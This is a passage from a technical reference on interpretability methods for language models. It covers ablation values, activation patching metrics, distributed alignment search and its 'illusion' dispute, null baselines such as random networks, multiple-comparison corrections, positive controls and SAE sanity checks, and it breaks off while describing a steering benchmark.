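Li and Janson separate two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one, or produce a contradictory mixture of information that did not occur in training. A researcher studying how much a component matters wants to measure only deletion.

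Optimising the constant reduces the damage caused by spoofing. Zero, the average and a resampled value all remove the same information, since none of them depends on the current prompt. If one replacement does less damage than another, the difference must therefore come from spoofing. Resampling can't do less damage than the best constant, because its damage is averaged over many replacement values, each of which does at least as much damage as the best constant.

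In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, zero ablation raised the loss nine times as much as the optimised constant did for the median head or MLP layer. Resampling raised it 5.6 times as much as the constant, substituting the average three times as much, and substituting the matched prompt's value only 1.1 times as much. By this measure, about 89% of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was an artefact of inserting zero.

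The ranking of components changed too. Li and Janson used the ranking from matched prompts as the reference, because matched prompts had been the best existing way to limit spoofing. The optimised constants produced the most similar ranking (a correlation of 0.907), followed by resampling (0.828), the average (0.825) and zero (0.590). These correlations are less informative if matched prompts are a poor reference, but that would not affect the ninefold gap in loss.

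Matched prompts are therefore the best default where they exist. Where they don't, the average is an easy substitute to compute, and an optimised constant is a more careful one. There is little reason to use zero. Papers should always state the replacement value, because it also affects how well a whole circuit appears to perform.

### When unnatural activations do harm

Patching part of one real activation into another can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and an experimenter takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The patched activation is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that with enough patches this happens for almost any shape the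 natural activations fill. They also measured it in practice for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping trained directions between prompts.

Moving an activation is harmless if the later layers don't respond to movement in that direction, but it can do harm if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs of that kind. Grant and colleagues give a small example with three hidden units. The network outputs class A if the units' total is above zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes to both B inputs.

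| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched inputs become class A, as the experimenter predicted. But in the first case the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input, so the experiment has confirmed the hypothesis through a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

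In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which successful interventions depended on them and were therefore misleading. The distance between the patched activation and the nearest natural ones did not work as a warning sign. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes in all four models. It is still worth reporting how far interventions move activations from the natural distribution, as Grant and colleagues advised, but a small distance doesn't rule out a misleading result.

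Liu and Chen then looked for natural hidden pathways in the unmodified models. They reran successful interventions while holding later neurons within their normal range for the same answer. If this weakened the decision by more than a typical margin, the decision had depended on abnormal activity. This never happened when the intervention replaced the whole activation with one from a matched prompt.

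That result is reassuring for ordinary patching, but the same check can miss abnormal combinations of neurons. On the planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of the misleading successes when only the combination was abnormal, compared with 80% to 94% when individual neurons left their normal range. Patching trained directions is riskier than patching whole activations, because training can find a hidden pathway. Repeating any intervention in several contexts helps, since Grant and colleagues show that a patch with no visible side effect in one context can change the output in another.

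### Probability, logit difference or KL divergence

Probability is the easiest measure to understand, but it can hide components that lower performance. Zhang and Nanda found a clear case in one of the negative name movers, head 10 in layer 11. They corrupted the IOI prompts with a name swap, which left the original right answer with an average probability of 0.03. Probability can't go below zero, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The average effect over all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. For a harmful head, that meant an effect below 0.003 − 0.030 = −0.027, close to the lowest possible value of −0.03. This head's effect was −0.022, so it wasn't detected.

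They found it with logit difference. They also tried corrupting the prompt with three unrelated names, which cut the right answer's probability to 0.0005. Neither negative name mover could then be detected by measuring probability, but both could still be detected with logit difference.

The same contribution also changes probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. A component that adds 2 to the right answer's logit raises that answer's probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 15% to about 57%. A large contribution near either end of the scale can therefore look smaller than a small one near the middle. The logit difference avoids this problem because most components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to linear in it.

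The choice of measure can change where a behaviour seems to happen. In the factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared patching effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the last token's effects were 1.74 times as large by probability but 0.77 times as large by logit difference. The same experiment therefore supports or contradicts the theory that the last token matters most, depending on the measure.

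Relative changes in probability can mislead in the other direction, by exaggerating differences between layers. One arithmetic study divided the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda got extremely sharp peaks with this measure, mostly because a swap makes the divisor tiny.

Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises if the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause the second. In the example from the start of this reference, the logit difference was 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. A patch that damaged the model and made all logits equal would give a difference of 0 and a normalised effect of (0 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.33, so the patched component would look useful. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to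 catch this.

The measure also stays the same when something raises the logits of both answers equally. This helps on the IOI task, because a head that raises all names equally doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". For behaviours without a single right answer, researchers can compare groups of tokens. Kulumba and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones.

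KL divergence compares the model's whole output with the clean run:

KL = Σ P_clean(token) × log(P_clean(token) / P_patched(token))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. KL is 0 if the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. You can compute it without choosing an answer, and it counts any departure from the clean output, whether the patch helps or hurts the task. This is useful for circuits with negative components, where leaving out the harmful heads can make a poor circuit look excellent on task performance. But KL also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as a shift in probability between two irrelevant words.

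Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, which adds little work once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most when the measures give different results. Accuracy is too coarse for exploration because a component can contribute a lot without changing the top answer. It is better suited to a final check of whether a circuit does the task.

### One layer or several

When patching a single layer has little effect, researchers often patch a sliding window of neighbouring layers. A window of five centred on layer 16 restores layers 14 to 18 together, and the plot shows the result at layer 16. Readers can easily mistake this for the effect of layer 16 alone.

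To see what patching a window of layers jointly adds, Zhang and Nanda also patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL separately and summed the effects over each window. In the original causal tracing set-up, which corrupts the prompt with noise and measures the effect in probability, the joint patch gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring neighbouring layers may stop corrupted information from passing between them, or that the layers may jointly do something that none of them can do alone. In either case, the result cannot be attributed to individual layers in the window. They recommend starting with single layers and widening only if the effects are too small to see.

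The effects of heads don't simply add up either. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, and replacing those of all the other heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing both groups lowered it by only 3.68, not the roughly 6.2 that the separate effects add up to. The other heads helped the model when the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs were corrupted.

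Single patches can't reveal this kind of dependence. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head changed. Patching the later head leaves the earlier one at its clean value, and patching the earlier head lets the later one recompute, so neither experiment answers the question. They propose changing the earlier head in two further runs, holding the later head at its clean output in one and replacing that output in the other.

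When Kadu and colleagues tried this on an S-inhibition head and a name mover in GPT-2 small, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They got similarly small changes on 24 new prompts, using criteria they had fixed in advance. The S-inhibition head affects where the name mover attends, but the effect of a given name mover output hardly depended on the S-inhibition head. They treat the result as exploratory. It shows that some single-head effects carry over, and that two more runs are enough to check a particular pair.

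### Recommended defaults

The evidence here on which tokens to corrupt, which value to insert and how many layers to patch comes from GPT-2 models from 2019, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. The evidence for using logit difference also comes from older models, but the main argument for it applies to models of any size, because probability can't fall below zero. Evidence from newer models supports the advice on direction. It supports the advice against noise only indirectly, because it shows that models can detect noise but not that a swap gives better results.

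| Choice | Default | Reason | Exception | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Swap in a similar word with the same number of tokens | The prompt stays natural | Use noise if no such word exists, and check that the model still writes normal text | GPT-2 and GPT-J |
| Tokens to corrupt | Try several | Each exposes different components | One is enough for a claim about that one difference | GPT-2 small only |
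| Direction | Patch both ways | Restoring tests sufficiency and corrupting tests necessity | One is enough for a claim about only sufficiency or only necessity | GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 |
| Replacement value | The value from a matched prompt | It inserts little misleading information | Use the average or an optimised constant if no matched prompt exists | GPT-2 small only |
| Measure | Logit difference, with the two logits checked separately | It treats equal contributions equally and reveals harmful components | Use KL divergence if the whole output matters, or accuracy for a final check | GPT-2 and GPT-J |
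| Number of layers | One at a time | The effect belongs to a known layer | Use a window if single effects are too small, and report it as a joint effect | GPT-2 XL only |

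## Intervening on a direction instead of a whole component

Patching a whole component replaces everything it carries. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at one token is a list of 768 numbers, which may represent the current word, its position, the topic and much else. To test a claim about one piece of this information, such as that the residual stream at that token encodes which name came first, researchers need to change only that piece.

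Single neurons rarely allow this, because one neuron often helps to represent several things. Many researchers instead assume that a model represents a feature as a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. For a direction *v* of length 1, the dot product *v* · *a* gives the position of activation *a* along it. To patch along *v* from prompt A into prompt B, the experimenter changes only that position:

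patched activation = *a*_B + (*v* · *a*_A − *v* · *a*_B) *v*

Researchers can also patch several directions at once, which together span a subspace.

### Learning a direction by optimisation

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training. Researchers start with a simple algorithm that the model might implement. On the IOI task, it could be "record whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". They then choose a place in the model and proceed as follows:

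1. Take two prompts with different recorded values, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "Mary and John".
2. Work out what the algorithm would output on the first prompt with the value from the second. It would now believe that the repeated name came second, so it would discard "Mary" and output "John".
3. Patch the model along a random direction and measure how far its output is from "John".
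4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to reduce this gap, without changing the model's weights, and repeat with many pairs of prompts.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the algorithm's output. Researchers normally fix the number of directions in advance, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number as well.

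Even a perfect score doesn't prove what a direction represents. The original DAS paper found perfect alignments on a task about whether one word entails another, but the representation turned out to consist of smaller parts that encoded the identities of the words.

### How a patch can open an unused route

DAS selects directions that change the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

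Let *d* and *o* be perpendicular directions of length 1. The activations on the two prompts differ only along *d*, by an amount *D*, so *a*_A − *a*_B = *D* *d*, but moving along *d* never affects the output. Moving along *o* would affect the output, but real prompts don't differ along it, so patching has no difference to copy. Patching along either direction alone therefore leaves the output unchanged.

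Now patch along *v* = (*d* + *o*)/√2:

1. The activations differ along *v* by *v* · (*D* *d*) = *D*/√2.
2. The patch therefore adds (*D*/√2) × (*d* + *o*)/√2 = (*D*/2) *d* + (*D*/2) *o*.
3. The output ignores the first term and responds to the second.

Patching along a direction at an angle α from *d* shifts the activation along *o* by *D* cos α sin α. The effect is strongest at 45°, an equal mix of *d* and *o*. If *D* is 4 and the logit difference changes by 1.5 for each unit along *o*, the patch at 45° changes the logit difference by 3.

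Patching the whole activation has no effect, because it also patches the perpendicular direction (*d* − *o*)/√2. That direction contributes a shift of −*D*/2 along *o*, which cancels the +*D*/2 shift from the first direction.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. An input *x* gives three hidden units the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

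| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| An equal mix of units 1 and 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Judged by the output alone, the mix is as good as unit 3, which carries the signal in normal use.

MLP layers have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on the output.

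### The illusion in GPT-2

On the IOI task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the later name mover heads away from one of the two name positions. The layer 8 MLP lies between these groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, using names, objects, places and a sentence template held out from training.

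The table shows the average percentage fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% would mean the model no longer preferred the right name. The figures in brackets are the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
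| Only the part of it that later computation uses | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Only the part of it that later computation ignores | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP results match the derivation. The learned direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it disappeared without the ignored part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect. The split between used and ignored parts is only approximate in the residual stream, because every direction there affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as used if it affected where the name movers attended.

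They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts and a separate direction for each pair. Patching an MLP layer along these directions often changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again vanished when they removed the ignored part or patched the whole MLP.

This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing didn't predict where ROME could edit a fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction. Without the ignored part of that direction, the intervention produced less than 0.1% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability. So a ROME edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, by opening a previously unused route.

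### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, DAS developers Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reran the IOI experiment and got almost the same accuracies, about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. But they reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, so a faithful direction will often include a part that has no effect there.

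Their example is unit 3 of the toy network. They removed its ignored part and calculated that patching along the remainder gives an output of 1.8, only 20% of the original effect. By that test, even the right answer looks like an illusion. But this calculation leaves the remainder at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code stretches it back to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected the stretching to widen the gap, but with it the patch gives an output of exactly 5, so unit 3 passes. The misleading mix of units 1 and 2 also passes, because the toy output depends on a single direction and both remainders point along it, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the test works.

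Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% accuracy as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial if the model was nearly undecided before the intervention. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component that supplies nearly half of the required shift matters even if it rarely changes the model's answer on its own.

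The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only makes the model return the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues would expect many directions to do that, but few of them to work on other facts.

The remaining question is partly what counts as a part of the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. Their conclusion assumes that an MLP layer is a meaningful unit. They also acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real position signals that cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the MLP random weights.

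The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on whether this MLP normally passes information about which name came first to later layers. The MLP's normal output hardly reflects the order of the names, and patching all of it doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name. But Wu and colleagues' reply does show that a direction can't be dismissed just because a large part of it is ignored.

### When a direction beats the whole activation

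The residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), even though Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that it was faithful. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute such results to the training objective. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output, as (*d* − *o*)/√2 does in the derivation. Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to select parts that exceed the whole.

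To test this, they trained DAS on the last activation before the output in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Patching that whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching only the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the prompt did. Across the models, most of the excess effect disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the prompt.

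Across six of the smaller models, there were 4,630 places where patching the whole activation had no clear effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. The DAS direction had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could have concluded that the models used nearly all of these places.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS uses an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses an activation as new variables, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. Its map is usually a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible function, they can match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five assumptions:

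1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for its layers to line up with the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation corresponds to exactly one input. A flexible enough map can therefore handle every case separately, and the third assumption ensures that some activation always gives the required output. The map can then implement the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network computes. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, but their theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map.

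In practice, training found good maps even where the fifth assumption failed. The experiments tried to match Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters to an IOI algorithm that records the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every step. A linear map came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

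The flexible maps did fail one test. When the training and test prompts used different names, accuracy on the test prompts was low.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Using a linear map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a feature in Pythia-1b that appeared to implement the rule. But the map had combined a direction that distinguishes gender with an unrelated one that controls the verb.

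They found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, where a similar map seemed to locate the "carry the one" step of two-digit addition in two dimensions. Ablating those dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result still gives reason to doubt that these dimensions carry the one.

### Four checks on a learned direction

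1. Patch the whole activation at the same place, with the same prompts and measure. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) does this first, to choose where to run DAS. If only the learned direction has an effect, don't conclude that the model uses that place. If the direction has a larger effect than the whole, report both and don't treat the excess as extra evidence. A null result for the whole activation can also mean that the model needs information from another token, so try patching the two together.

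2. Split the direction into the part that later computation uses and the part it ignores, then patch along each. Inside an MLP, the layer's output weights determine the split exactly. A large drop without the ignored part is a warning, and it is most serious when the whole activation has no effect either. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where earlier layers can't send information around the patch.

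3. Start with the simplest map, and report how the score changes as you allow more flexible ones. If only a flexible map works, check whether it works equally well on a model that can't do the task.

4. Test on names, objects and sentence templates that you didn't use in training. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names, its effect was much larger on those prompts than on new ones. This check catches overfitting but not the illusion: the MLP direction's 46.7% effect came from prompts with new names and a new template.

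## Controls, baselines and held-out data

The flexible maps used by Sutter and colleagues fitted networks with random weights perfectly, so the maps' high scores on trained networks meant little. That comparison used a null baseline, which is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find. Other controls test whether the researcher picked the best of many attempts, whether the method would miss a real effect, or whether a much simpler method would do as well.

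### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

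Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, repeated the exercise on BERT, a 2018 language model. They gave it random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each review. Some of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

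These two results have different causes. The correlations were individually weak, and Méloux and colleagues expect that correcting for multiple tests, which they deliberately did not do, would remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the network, unlike the salmon, received information about the sentiment in its input. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can learn that the scrambled version of "terrible" goes with negative reviews, even though the network did nothing to work out the sentiment.

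Adebayo and colleagues (2018) used random weights as a control and found that some saliency maps still look plausible after the model's weights are randomized. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then described what activated each feature, and they scored each description by how well it helped a model identify the words the feature responded to.

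Trained and random networks had similar scores in the largest model and differed more clearly in the smallest. Heap and colleagues also checked the scoring method by replacing each word's embedding with new random noise every time the word occurred. The scores fell to near chance, so the measure can detect an absence of structure.

A random network passes because it still gives each word the same embedding every time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that responds to a single word, and describing the feature that way is accurate. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few words. The SAEs learned different kinds of features from trained and random networks, but the usual score didn't show the difference.

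### A significance test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a test:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights, rerun the whole analysis and record the score. Repeat this for *B* random networks.
3. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one, and compute *p* = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1).

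If 3 of 100 random networks do as well, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, *p* is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none do as well, since 1/21 is about 0.048. Shi and colleagues had earlier devised hypothesis tests for whole circuits.

With 100 random networks, the test changed the results of three probing experiments:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network against simple guessing | Trained network against random networks |
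|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film reviews, from BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, from BERT | The middle layers are the most accurate | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from Pythia-160m | The embeddings alone are about 100 standard deviations better | The last layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

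The random networks in the places experiment kept their trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers added. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after random layers, and was slightly higher than that after trained layers.

BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the result in the first row. Words alone predict a review's sentiment well, so a probe on averaged activations has little room to show what else the network learned. Méloux and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech, where the aim is to measure how much the trained network adds to the information in the words.

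### Stricter nulls

A network with random weights is a weak baseline for any result that depends on the model's behaviour, because it hasn't learned that behaviour. GPT-2 small's name mover heads would do far better on the indirect object identification (IOI) task than heads with random weights, but so might many other trained heads. Similarly, a probe that does better on the trained model than on a random network doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Stricter baselines differ from the original experiment in fewer ways, and each one tests a more specific explanation for the result.

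| Null | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers | Randomise everything except the embeddings | The words already contained the information |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random among the examples and repeat the analysis | The procedure finds patterns in noise |
| Control task | Give each word a random label, the same one every time, and train the probe to predict it | The probe memorised the words |
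| Random components | Intervene on the same number of components from the same layers | Any components at that depth would do |
| Random directions | Add a random vector of the same length at the same place | Any disturbance of that size would do |
| Partly frozen method | Fix part of the method at random values and train the rest | The score doesn't depend on what that part learned |

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks for probes in 2019. A control task gives each word a fixed, random label. "Dog" might always get label 7 and "run" label 2, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the pairings. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task, while a larger probe scores 96% and 92%. The linear probe's result is better evidence about the model,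 because its selectivity is 25 points and the larger probe's is only 4. Shuffling labels between individual examples wouldn't reveal the larger probe's ability to memorise, because it leaves no consistent pairings to learn.

An experiment on steering shows why random components should come from the same layers. Steering changes a model's activations to move its text towards a chosen concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each SAE feature an output score, based on how probable its associated words became when they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Without selection, steered texts contained 0.5 to 0.6 of these words on average. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size had no significant effect.

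But features with high output scores are mostly in late layers, so selecting by output score might only have been selecting for depth. Arad and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within the late layers. The average there was already about 0.8 without selection, and selecting by output score again raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4. Depth therefore explains some of the original gain, and the output score explains the rest.

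Random directions can also be too weak a control. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.04 with any given feature, so it barely affects the feature. A stricter control samples directions that match the natural spread of the activations, then rescales them to the right length. The control should also get as much tuning as the method it is compared with. In Wang and Veitch's experiments, random heads looked much worse than the chosen heads until the edit was optimized separately for each set.

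In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an SAE instead of randomising the language model. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that determine what activates each feature, but still trained its threshold. In a softer version of the first, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

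These baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's output. The gap was larger for reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). Each baseline still learned a lot from the real activations, so the result doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing. Even with a similarity of 0.8, up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) can be learned. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that these scores can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

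### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a behaviour and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, about 7 heads (144 × 0.05 = 7.2) will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is more than 99.9%.

Zhang and Nanda counted any head two or more standard deviations from the average as a finding, which has the same problem. If the heads' effects followed a bell curve, this rule would pick out six or seven of them whether or not any mattered. The heads they found belonged to a known circuit, which is much better evidence than passing the threshold.

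The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/144 = 0.00035, and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 0.05/144, and counts that one and all those before it as significant.

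A test against random networks needs many of them for its results to stay significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. A *p*-value of 0.00035 requires at least 2,879 random networks. Even for BERT's 12 layers, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042, which is lower than the smallest *p*-value that 100 random networks can give. With 100 random networks under Benjamini–Hochberg, no layer could pass unless at least three did. Researchers can use fewer random networks if they record only the highest score across all the heads or layers in each one, and compare every score from the real network with those maximums.

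Selection also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose again that no head has any effect, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest of the 144 measured effects will average about 0.26 logits. If the researcher picks that head using half of the prompts and measures it again on the other half, the second measurement will average zero. Testing again also removes most false positives. About seven heads will pass by chance on the first half, and an average of 0.36 of them will also pass on the second.

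Splitting the prompts in half increases the random error by about 40%. The researcher has to make every choice on the first half, including the layer, the strength of the intervention and the cut-off for a large effect. Near-duplicate prompts belong in the same half. For the IOI task, this means keeping all sentences from a template in the same half, since they may differ only in their names.

### Positive controls

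A positive control tests a method on a model whose workings the researcher already knows. This is needed because a method that finds nothing in a random network may also find nothing in a trained one. Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every component is known, but the weights look unlike those of an ordinary model. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to follow known circuits, which gives them more natural weights.

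When the circuit is already known, a researcher can count both the heads a method misses and the heads it wrongly includes. If the circuit has 10 heads and the method returns 12, 8 of them correct, it has found 80% of the circuit, and 67% of the heads it returned are correct. Liu and Chen's planted pathways were also a positive control.

Korznikov and colleagues built a positive control for SAEs from artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each activation by adding up 20 of them on average. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and almost all of the recovered features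 were among the most common.

The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another kind found only 3 of the 3,200. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't mean that an SAE has found the right features. The failure rates may not apply to language models, because the artificial activations are unusually dense, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with about one for every 14 in a typical SAE from the same study.

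### Simple baselines and the steering dispute

A method can pass all these controls and still be less useful than a much simpler one. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, made baselines a theme of its 2026 reproducibility challenge, which asked researchers to recheck published results against stronger, random and trivial baselines. A dispute over SAEs shows how much a method's apparent usefulness can depend on this comparison.

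Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from automatic labels of SAE features. For each method and concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored it on five others. A language model graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

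score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

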